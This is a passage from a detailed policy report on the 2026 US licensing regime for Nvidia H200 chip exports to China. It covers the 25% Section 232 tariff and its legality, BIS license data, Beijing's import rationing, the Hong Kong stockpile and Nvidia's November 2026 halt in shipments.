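BIS would presume denial of an application for 50,000 B200s, however careful the buyer was, because the chip exceeds both technical limits. Its TPP of 36,000 is 71% above the limit, and its bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second is 23% above.

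Nvidia could not easily get around this by slowing the B200 down. It would have to cut the TPP by about 42% and the bandwidth by about 19%, and the volume cap would treat the slower chip as a different product because it identifies chips by their specifications. The cap limited exports to China to 50% of a product's U.S. sales, so Nvidia could export none of the slower chips if it had sold none in the United States. BIS's summary of the rule also says that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. These provisions made it much harder for Nvidia to win case-by-case review with a chip designed for China.

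### What BIS could check after delivery

BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it considered appropriate. How much it could confirm depended mainly on whether the evidence was in the United States or China.

| Condition | Who has the evidence | Could BIS check it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications | Nvidia and the laboratory | Yes, from test results and retained samples, if any |
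| Volume cap | Nvidia | Yes, from sales and shipping records |
| No delay to American orders | Nvidia and its American customers | Mostly, from order books and complaints |
| No diverted factory capacity | Nvidia and TSMC | Partly; it depends on what TSMC would have made instead |
| Physical security | The buyer | Only by visiting the data center |
| Customer checks and remote users | The buyer | Only with access to the buyer's records |
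| No military use | The buyer and its customers | Hardly; it rests on their word |
| Limits on model weights | The buyer and its customers | Hardly; it rests on their word |

American inspectors can visit a data center in mainland China only if the Chinese government lets them in. They could then count the chips and check the locks, but they would learn little about how customers use the chips. None of the nine certifications requires the buyer to send BIS regular reports after delivery, though BIS could add that requirement to an individual license.

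Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov. China has a policy of breaking down the barriers between civilian companies and the military. A military laboratory might rent the chips through a civilian company or a university, which would look like an ordinary customer to the cloud company.

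Model weights are even harder to track than chips. The 50,000 H200s would fill a large building, but a model with 70 billion parameters can fit on a portable drive, so a customer could copy it and give it to anyone without moving any chips.

If BIS discovered a violation, it could refuse the buyer's next application or put the company on the Entity List, but the chips would already be in China. BIS had little chance in the first months to learn how well the conditions worked. In July 2026, Kessler told lawmakers that the number of chips shipped under the licenses was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

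## The 25% tariff: how Washington collected its share

Trump imposed the 25% tariff on January 14, 2026, the day after BIS announced its licensing rule. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict or tax imports on national security grounds. The Federal Register published his proclamation as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It turned what Trump had described as a share of Nvidia's sales into a duty on chips entering the United States, though its main text does not mention China, exports or the H200.

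### Why the payment became an import duty

The Constitution lets Congress tax imports but not exports, and the 15% share of H20 sales had looked like an export tax. Citing the Wall Street Journal, heise online's *AI Chips for China* reported that the government had to present its export tax as an import duty to get around that limit.

To collect the tariff, Washington needed the chips to enter the United States, but there was no commercial reason to send them there. The BIS rule created one by requiring laboratory tests in the United States and setting a presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries. BIS explained why the laboratory had to be independent of the chipmakers, but not why it had to do the tests in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cited media reports that it is "widely accepted" that the review exists to let the government collect its money.

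The tariff's legal basis was an investigation of semiconductor imports that the Commerce Department had begun in April 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delivered the results on December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 decision. Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence threatens national security. He recommended an immediate tariff on "a very narrow category of semiconductors" at 25%, the rate Trump had already announced for the H200. He also recommended broader tariffs later, with discounts for companies that invest in American production.

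### The chips that owe the duty

The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges of performance, and to machines and parts that contain such chips. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* gives the ranges:

- a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, or
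- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The first range covers the H200. The second was evidently written to cover AMD's MI325X, the other chip the White House named as an example. Most of Nvidia's other data-center chips fall outside both ranges.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within a taxed range? |
|---|---|---|---|
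| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| H200 NVL | 13,368 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No, both too low |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

On these figures, the tariff would not apply to the lower-power H200 NVL, even though that chip qualifies for the easier license review. It is unclear whether officials intended this. The tariff does not apply to the H20 either, so it did not give the 15% deal a legal basis.

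An H200 is exempt from the tariff if it is for one of seven uses in the United States: data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarized the result as a tariff on chips that are "not intended for use in the United States".

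The definitions leave a small group of American buyers without an exemption, which matters for the legal argument. For customs purposes, a US data center is one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A large bank that imported H200s for a 10-megawatt data center to answer customers' questions would seem to owe the 25%, because it is not a startup or a public body and answering customers is not research.

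*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) credits the data center exemption for $143.2 billion of processing units entering the United States almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. The exemption can't be the whole reason, since Blackwell systems made up most of Nvidia's shipments in that period and a chip like the B200 is outside the taxed ranges anyway.

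### One chip's route from Taiwan to China

1. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan. Nvidia pays TSMC and its other suppliers, including those of the memory.
2. The finished chip travels to the United States. In an ordinary sale to China, it would have gone straight to the customer.
3. The importer declares the chip's type and value to customs, and owes 25% of that value. Importers generally have to deposit the duty within ten working days of the chip's entry. Nvidia treats the duty as its own cost in its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026.
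4. The laboratory tests a sample from the shipment. Nvidia has to arrange the tests, so it presumably pays for them too.
5. Nvidia exports the chip under its license, and the US government charges nothing at this point.
6. The chip arrives in mainland China, either directly or through Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. The buyer needs import approval for the mainland and pays any Chinese import taxes.

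The duty is therefore due before Nvidia knows whether the chip will pass its test or whether Beijing will allow it to be imported. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia could not recover any duty it had paid on those chips, even if they never reached a customer.

A company that imports goods and then exports them unused can normally reclaim up to 99% of the duty, a refund called drawback. Trump ruled this out in clause 6 of the proclamation. Without that clause, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from chips on their way to China. Trump had already excluded drawback from his Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum.

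Companies may have had other ways to avoid the duty. It applies to goods "entered for consumption", meaning formally admitted to the American market. Companies can keep goods in a foreign trade zone, where they pay no duty until the goods enter that market, and they normally pay none on goods sent from a zone to another country. The proclamation fixes the tariff treatment of covered chips when they enter a zone, but the duty is still charged only if the chips later enter for consumption. U.S. Customs and Border Protection also left in place a chapter of the tariff schedule that includes duty-free temporary imports, such as goods brought in for testing.

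Under the customs rules, then, a chip imported only for a laboratory test seems like a good candidate for duty-free treatment. But Nvidia wrote that any H200 shipped under the licensing program is subject to the tariff. Its licenses may have required ordinary entry. Even if they didn't, Trump had made the 25% a condition of allowing the sales, and Nvidia would have been foolish to risk angering him by using customs rules to avoid it.

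### The customs value of a $30,000 chip

Dong quotes Trump as saying the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". The tariff is 25% of the customs value, which can be much lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

US customs law usually values goods at the price in the sale that brings them to the United States, plus some costs, such as parts that the buyer gave the manufacturer for free. It does not add design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an Nvidia chip's value. If the relevant sale is the one from the manufacturers to Nvidia, the customs value could therefore be close to the cost of production. If it is Nvidia's sale to the Chinese company, the value would be close to the full price. Nvidia has not disclosed which value it declares.

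Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was 75% in the July quarter. At that margin, an H200 sold for a hypothetical $30,000 would cost $7,500 to make and bring in a gross profit of $22,500 before the duty. The table compares three possible customs values for that chip.

| Customs value | Duty at 25% | Duty as a share of the $30,000 price | Gross profit if Nvidia absorbs the duty | Price if the customer pays the duty |
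|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $7,500 | 25% | $15,000 | $37,500 |
| $18,000 | $4,500 | 15% | $18,000 | $34,500 |
| $7,500 | $1,875 | 6.25% | $20,625 | $31,875 |

If the customs value is less than 60% of the sale price, the government gets less from the 25% tariff than it would have from a 15% share of revenue, so Trump's increase from 15% to 25% could have reduced its receipts. Because the tariff is charged on customs value, total receipts are also hard to estimate from Nvidia's sales figures alone.

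The duty also depends on whether the chips are imported alone or inside a larger product, because it applies to the whole article. If Nvidia imported eight of these chips inside a server worth $300,000, the duty would be $75,000, compared with $60,000 for the eight chips alone at their full price.

The last column assumes the customs value stays the same when Nvidia raises its price. If customs used the higher price as the value, the duty would rise too, and Nvidia would have to charge $40,000 to keep $30,000.

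Nvidia absorbed the tariff. It wrote in the July filing that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to customers and did not expect to do so on later sales. It gave no reason, but Beijing was restricting purchases and demand for the H200 had weakened, which made it hard for Nvidia to raise prices. Even in the worst case in the table, Nvidia would still make $15,000 on each chip, which explains why it was willing to sell.

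The Treasury also gains less than the full duty, because Nvidia can deduct the duty as a business expense. At the standard 21% rate, a $7,500 duty could lower Nvidia's federal income tax by up to $1,575.

### The president's authority under Section 232

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used this law for his "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, but he had imposed the chip tariff under Section 232, so the ruling did not strike it down. If anything, the ruling helped him, since the Court observed that Section 232, unlike the emergency law, does authorize duties. The Court had already allowed presidents to charge license fees on imports under Section 232 in a 1976 case about oil.

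Section 232 lets presidents impose tariffs, but only to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the chip tariff does this. Lutnick complained that American buyers depend on foreign chips, but Trump exempted nearly all the chips those buyers use. He taxed chips that enter the country briefly for testing and would not have come to the United States without the BIS rule. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", which is the reverse of what Congress authorized.

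In the government's favor, encouraging American production is a normal aim of a Section 232 tariff, and a company could avoid this one by making its chips for China in the United States. But the tariff gives Nvidia very little reason to move production. Its licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the July quarter, and it is unlikely to set up a production line for an older chip with such uncertain sales.

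Courts have traditionally given presidents some discretion under tariff laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that this may be changing after Loper Bright v. Raimondo, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. A judge would also want to read Lutnick's report, which did not appear to be public in March 2026.

### An import duty on chips bound for China

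If the tariff is really a tax on exports, Section 232 can't authorize it, because Congress has no power to tax exports and so can't give that power to the president. The government can also no longer call the payment voluntary, as it could with the H20 deal, because importers have to pay a tariff.

The government's best argument is that the duty falls due when a chip arrives in the United States, and Nvidia owes it even if the chip never leaves. The Export Clause also allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as income tax. The chip tariff could qualify as a general tax if it also applied to some chips that stay in the country, such as those of the bank with the small data center, and did not apply to American-made chips that go to China.

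If two identical H200s arrive in the United States on the same flight from Taiwan, one bound for a 200-megawatt data center in Texas and the other for Alibaba in China, the importer owes no duty on the first and up to $7,500 on the second. The only reason for the difference is that the second chip will be exported. The Supreme Court has described a permissible general tax as one that does not fall on goods "because of their intended exportation", but this duty appears to fall on the second chip for that reason.

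As in the insurance cases, the Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany every cargo, even though the tax did not fall on the goods themselves. Dong argues that the H200's stop in the United States is similar, because BIS made it a required step on the way to China. Like the 15% payment, the duty depends on the value of the chips, so it is hard to defend as a user fee.

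The challengers have the better argument because courts look at how a tax works in practice, not just what the government calls it. Their case would be weaker if customs records showed that American companies had paid the duty on a substantial number of chips for their own use. If the duty had been collected only on chips bound for China, the government's claim that it was a general import tariff would be very hard to believe.

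The ban on license fees raises a similar problem. The government can point out that customs collects the money under a different law and BIS charges nothing for the application. Opponents can reply that the charge is still connected with the license because Trump introduced the tariff and the new license policy together.

### The shareholder lawsuit and who else could sue

In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court. They argued that export control law prohibits the government from demanding payment for a license, but they asked the court only for access to company records. Shareholders often seek such records to decide whether to sue a company's directors. The Congressional Research Service described no other lawsuit over the arrangement in its March 2026 analysis.

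Nvidia's decision to absorb the duty changes who else could sue. Dong suggested that Chinese customers could challenge the tariff because it raised their prices, although they would have little wish to. If they paid no more than before, they were not injured in this way. However, the duty lowers Nvidia's taxable profit, which helps Dong's argument that states such as California could sue over lost corporate tax. A state would lose very little per chip because it taxes Nvidia's profit only in proportion to its share of Nvidia's sales, but courts have let states sue over the loss of specific tax revenue.

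### The objection that Washington was selling a security exception

Even if the courts upheld every part of the arrangement, one could still object that the government should not take money for relaxing a security control. Dong argues that the government must decide on export licenses based on the merits of the exports, not to raise revenue. A government that earns money on every licensed chip has a reason to approve more of them, and other companies may conclude that they too can pay to avoid export controls.

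The administration replies that it allowed the sales because they were good policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release on the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler wrote that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". On this view, the H200 had become safe enough to sell under conditions, and the sales would help the American technology industry. BIS can also refuse a buyer even if Nvidia is willing to pay the duty, and the reviewers do not receive the money.

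This answers part of the objection. There is no evidence that BIS approved any particular buyer in order to collect the tariff, and the sums are tiny next to the federal budget. But if selling the H200 to China is good for American technology, it is odd to tax those sales and no others. Trump announced the permission to sell and the payment in the same post. According to Huang, Trump came down from 50% to 25% through bargaining, though the chip's security risk had not changed.

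Nvidia absorbed the duty, so Chinese buyers paid the same price for their chips. The tariff therefore gave them no reason to buy fewer, which is one way it could in principle have served security.

### The tariff in December 2026

The tariff appears to still be in force. Under the proclamation, it continues until the president expressly reduces, changes or ends it, and he is not known to have done so. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, described it as in effect in late August. Lutnick was due to update Trump on the data-center chip market by July 1 so that Trump could decide whether to modify the tariff, but the government had not published that update when Stan wrote.

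The administration has talked mostly about adding tariffs. Lutnick said it wanted a broad semiconductor tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that in early December Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not build factories in the United States. Lee also described a proposal for duties of up to 25% on South Korean products, but it comes under a different trade law and is unrelated to the H200.

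Nvidia's halt in November left the tariff in place, but the government had no new shipments to tax because Nvidia was no longer sending H200s through American customs on their way to China. If Nvidia resumed shipments under the same rules, it would owe the 25% again.

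## Licenses granted and chips delivered

By May 11, 2026, BIS had licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, only a small fraction of the licensed Nvidia chips had reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing would not let them in.

News reports often mix up the chips Nvidia requested, those BIS licensed, those Nvidia shipped and those the Chinese authorities admitted to the mainland. Nvidia's revenue is a separate measure, because the company can count a chip as sold before or after it enters the mainland.

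### 3.4 million chips requested, 879,868 licensed

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license records on November 19, 2026, under the national interest exception in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

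The main document is a BIS summary, dated May 11, 2026, of applications since December 2025 to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China. The companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 21 applications for 879,868 of them, or about 26%, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). It is unclear how many of the remaining 2.56 million chips BIS had refused and how many were still waiting for a decision.

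Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the low share as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the share also depends on how much the companies asked for. On December 19, 2025, before BIS had written its new rule, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Alibaba's requests totaled 950,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. At $30,000 each, those would have cost $28.5 billion. Companies that expected BIS to cut their orders had reason to ask for more than they needed.

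BIS seems to have cut the large orders by applying a quota. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that each approved company could buy up to 75,000 chips, and the records show several buyers with exactly that number. Alibaba received 75,000 of the 950,000 it requested. Baidu and the carmaker BYD received less than the quota, but ServerNews wrote that BIS had approved their requests in full.

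ServerNews wrote the same about Tencent, which is hard to reconcile with the application for 445,000 chips. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one, or ServerNews may be wrong.

The table combines the allotments from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) with dates for the Pentagon list from ServerNews. Each company's figures include those of its subsidiaries.

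| Buyer | Nvidia H200s | AMD MI325Xs | On the Pentagon list when BIS granted the license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | No, on the list from June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | No, on the list from June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | No, on the list from June 2026 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not among the four companies the committee named |
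| DiDi | – | 75,000 | Not among the four |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | Not among the four |
| Other companies | About 308,000 | – | Unclear |
| Total | About 580,000 | 300,000 | |

The row for other companies is the total minus the chips attributed to the named buyers. With a quota of 75,000 each, at least five more companies would be needed to account for those 308,000 H200s, so Nvidia would have had at least ten licensed buyers. That fits press reports from May of about ten buyers, including the online retailer JD.com.

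Tencent and ByteDance each received 150,000 chips, twice the supposed quota, because BIS licensed 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. The quota therefore seems to have applied to each chipmaker separately, like the volume cap in the January rule.

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped", so no chips had left under them by May 11, when the records end. Nvidia said the review and licensing process took "more than half a year", which would put its end in June or later. BIS may therefore have granted further licenses that the committee did not publish.

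### The companies on the Pentagon list

The committee stressed that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the 2026 version of the Pentagon list. Together they could buy 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total BIS licensed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, but that figure is their share of licensed chips. Nobody has published a breakdown by buyer of the chips Nvidia and AMD sent.

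Of the companies that received licenses, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies at the time. It received 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 but then withdrew that version of the list. BIS had approved their licenses by May 11, before the Pentagon named them again in June.

BIS approved a larger total for Tencent than for any other company on the Pentagon's list, knowing that the Pentagon had linked Tencent to the Chinese military. This was legal under the January rule, which does not refer to the list. The other three companies were not on a list in force when BIS approved their licenses, but the February version had already shown that the Pentagon linked them to the Chinese military too. BIS does not appear to have revoked their licenses after June.

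### The suspected smuggling fronts

Mast's other main complaint was about intermediaries. Several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two Chinese firms that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The committee's summary added a third, Aivres Systems, and said public reports had raised questions about the risk that chips would be diverted to someone other than the licensed buyer.

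The evidence against Maginfra and New Matrix comes largely from the New York Times, which reported in November that they had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm replied to CNBC's questions. Mast called both firms "fake companies".

It is less clear whether BIS approved any sales involving intermediaries. Mast spoke conditionally, saying it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had done so. The published totals don't show whether it did, since an application can name an intermediary and still be rejected.

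According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Identical ratings are little help in deciding which sales need a closer look, though BIS and the other departments could reach their own view. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies consult on each decision and that Congress had received information on both refusals and approvals.

### Beijing's refusals from January to May

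Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Beijing was still blocking imports and customs officers turned the chip away, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*, a repost of a news report.

Two weeks later, Beijing seemed to change its position. On January 28, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were waiting for approval. Huang was visiting China that week.

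These approvals came with conditions that the government had not finished writing. According to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, one of Reuters' sources said that the terms were too restrictive and that companies were not turning their approvals into orders. Nvidia then delivered nothing for months. The January decision is therefore best understood as permission in principle, and the 400,000 figure should not be included in counts of chips that entered China.

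Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that the delay was due to Beijing, which had not let companies buy the chips "because they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic ...", Quartz reported.

In mid-May, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, with Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Lenovo confirmed that it was one of the companies Nvidia's license covered. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* added that Nvidia had not shipped any chips. That was still true when the summit ended, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cited Tech Times.

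Reuters gave the same reason as Lutnick, that Chinese companies had backed away from deals after Beijing gave them direction. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing because the administration had promised revenue from the sales, but Reuters had its own sources. The United States had licensed about 580,000 H200s by then, so a shortage of American licenses can't explain why none had arrived.

### The limited imports after July

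Nvidia had made its first deliveries by mid-July. Kessler testified on July 14 that the quantity was "trivial." Quaggin reported that this testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so it does not show that any chips had reached the mainland by then.

That same month, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the chips for training models. Total approvals might stay under 200,000, according to a later Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Even 200,000 would have been about a third of the H200s BIS had licensed.

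In August, Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but the BIS records list 75,000 H200s for each company. James may have used an estimate, or BIS may have raised the allowance after May.

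Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, one of Reuters' sources said. That is about 13% of the total for a company licensed to buy 75,000. If "several" means three to five companies, together they had 30,000 to 50,000 chips. Three sources also said that small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

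The easier American review applied only to chips used in China, but under its condition Beijing would not admit most of the licensed chips. If a Chinese company had wanted to install the other 65,000 at a data center in Singapore, for example, BIS would have reviewed the license application with a presumption of denial.

### Why Beijing rationed the H200

The H200 made two of Beijing's goals conflict. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that the country's chipmakers would have the money and experience to improve. But it also wanted its AI companies to train competitive models, and they were short of good chips.

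Depending on Nvidia was also risky. Washington had cut off the H20 within days in April 2025, and it could do the same with the H200. A company that had built its data centers and software around Nvidia would then have to start again.

H200s were so scarce by the end of October 2026 that sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight of them for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, or somewhat over $100,000. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Few buyers would have paid so much for the H200, which went on sale in 2024, if Chinese chips had been an adequate replacement.

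Beijing tried to satisfy both aims by treating training and inference differently. Companies could get H200s for training, but officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference, according to The Information.

Inference is easier than training to move to weaker chips. A company can answer a customer's question on one server, and if that server is slow, it can buy more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, so a slow or unreliable chip holds up the others. Nvidia's software also helps more in training, where developers keep changing their methods. For inference, engineers can adapt a finished model to a Chinese chip once and then run it for months.

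The division also reserved for Chinese chipmakers a large market that grows as companies gain users and need more inference chips. But it wasted some of the H200's advantage, since the chip's extra memory and bandwidth help mostly with inference.

Beijing could influence state buyers through procurement rules. The government certified nine Chinese AI chips for three years, including models from Huawei and Alibaba. Tom's Hardware described the result as in effect a shopping list for government agencies and central state-owned companies. Such a list does not bind private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which is probably why Beijing relied on import approval to influence what they bought.

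Beijing could do all of this without openly banning the H200. Case-by-case approval let officials admit more chips if Chinese models fell behind and fewer if Chinese chipmakers increased production. Officials could also use large-scale approval as leverage in negotiations with Washington, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

### Nvidia's revenue from the H200 in China

Nvidia had H200 revenue from China in only two quarters before its halt.

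| Quarter ending | H200 revenue from China | Share of data-center revenue | H200s at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | None | 0% | 0 |
| April 26, 2026 | None | 0% | 0 |
| July 26, 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% | Under 30,000 |
| October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | 80,000 |

The zeros are based on reports that Nvidia had shipped none of the chips by mid-May. The July quarter ended 12 days after Kessler's testimony. The upper limit of $0.9 billion for that quarter is 1% of the $89.0 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported, and the upper limit of 30,000 chips is 5% of the H200s licensed by May.

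Nvidia disclosed the $2.4 billion on November 17. Its August forecast for the October quarter had assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, presumably because the company could not predict what Beijing would approve. The sum was small next to the quarter's $107.6 billion of data-center revenue.

Nvidia did not publish the number of chips sold, so the table assumes a price of $30,000 each, as in the earlier tariff example. This is plausible because the mainland price of a server in autumn 2025 works out at roughly $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server and the seller's profit. The October quarter's revenue of $2.4 billion would mean 120,000 chips at $20,000 each, or 60,000 at $40,000. Inquisitr described this revenue as coming from the H200 "and related" chips, so the number of H200s could be somewhat lower.

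If the assumed price is right, Nvidia sold fewer than about 110,000 H200s to China over the two quarters, less than a fifth of the number BIS had licensed by May.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters reported on November 5 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia, the big Chinese buyers, the Hong Kong government and the Chinese ministries did not comment.

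This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would bring in $18 billion, more than five times the $3.3 billion Nvidia earned from the H200 in China over both quarters. If that revenue covered all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have sold them for about $5,500 each, while mainland sellers were asking nearly 20 times as much.

The stockpile is also slightly larger than the roughly 580,000 H200s that BIS had licensed by May 11, even without counting the chips that had already reached the mainland. BIS may have licensed more in the summer, but Nvidia said after the committee's release that it had made "limited shipments" under the program, which seems inconsistent with 600,000 chips.

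Nvidia may have shipped the chips without yet selling them. A company usually records revenue only when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips in a warehouse that Nvidia controls would count as inventory. This would explain the gap in revenue, but it would also mean Nvidia shipped and paid duty on hundreds of thousands of chips while Beijing was refusing to approve large imports. Nvidia could have avoided the duty by keeping the chips in Taiwan until the approvals came.

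Timing explains very little of the gap. Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, 11 days before the Reuters report, and the company would have had to sell roughly $15 billion of H200s in those 11 days to close it. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a report on Nvidia's November results, the company also left licensed Hopper chips out of its forecast for the following quarter.

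Some of the chips may have come from other sellers. Nvidia has sold H200s around the world since 2024, and a trader could have bought some in another country and sent them to Hong Kong. Nvidia would then have recorded the revenue long ago, under a different customer. Reuters reported that intermediaries were bringing chips into the mainland, but only in small quantities. There is no evidence of unlicensed trade on the scale of half a million chips.

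Nvidia might also have recorded part of the revenue under another heading. Customers in China and Hong Kong made up about 9.5% of its total revenue in the October quarter, Inquisitr reported, or around $11 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion leaves $8.6 billion for everything else they bought. Even if they had spent all of that on H200s, which is very unlikely, it would have paid for only another 287,000.

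Finally, the 600,000 figure may be wrong, or may refer to something other than chips in a warehouse. It is suspiciously close to the number of H200s BIS had licensed to Nvidia by May. Reuters' sources may have meant chips that buyers had reserved or were allowed to receive, and Reuters may have thought these were already in Hong Kong. That would remove most of the conflict, but it is a guess, and Reuters wrote plainly that the chips were in storage.

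The reports agree much more closely on how many chips reached the mainland. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia sold up to about 110,000, of which the large buyers had perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 on the mainland. The rest could easily be part of a stockpile in Hong Kong, whatever its size.

### What the tariff brought in

The 25% tariff on the October quarter's sales would have raised at most $600 million, assuming the customs value equaled the price the Chinese customers paid. If the customs value was 60% of the price, the duty was $360 million. If Nvidia declared a value close to its production costs, at a quarter of the price, the duty was about $150 million.

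The July quarter adds at most about $220 million. The upper limit for all the H200s Nvidia had sold to China by October 25 is therefore a little over $800 million. If Beijing had let in all 580,000 licensed H200s at $30,000 each, the tariff could have raised more than $4.3 billion.

These are estimates based on Nvidia's revenue, not customs figures. They leave out the duty on chips that Nvidia had imported but not yet sold, and on any MI325X chips that AMD sent to China.

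Customs receipts could therefore help show how large the Hong Kong stockpile was and whether it came through the United States. Nvidia would have owed $4.5 billion in duty on 600,000 H200s brought through the United States if the duty was based on their full price, and more than $1.1 billion if it was based on production cost. Receipts well above $800 million from the H200 alone would mean that Nvidia had imported many more of the chips than it had sold. Receipts of $200 million would suggest that the stockpile was much smaller than Reuters reported, or that most of it had reached Hong Kong without passing through the United States.

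## Nvidia's halt of November 17, 2026

Colette Kress said on Nvidia's earnings call that the company's forecast included no licensed Hopper products and that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China." Reuters reported that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

### What Kress said and left open

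Kress spoke of Hopper products in general. The H20 is also a Hopper chip that needs a license, so the halt seems to cover it as well as the H200. It does not cover Nvidia's gaming chips or networking equipment.

Kress used the present tense to describe what Nvidia was doing and promised nothing about the future, but several news organizations made her statement stronger. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* used the future tense. So did the Chinese translations in Now Finance's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* and Caixin, where Kress says that Nvidia "will no longer ship" the chips. Readers in China therefore saw something close to a commitment.

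Kress also did not say when the shipments stopped. Nvidia's quarter ended 23 days before the call, on October 25. Jensen Huang ran the company for the first 18 of those days, so Nvidia may have sent its last H200 to China while he was still in charge. If it did, neither his departure nor the new BIS rule could have caused the halt.

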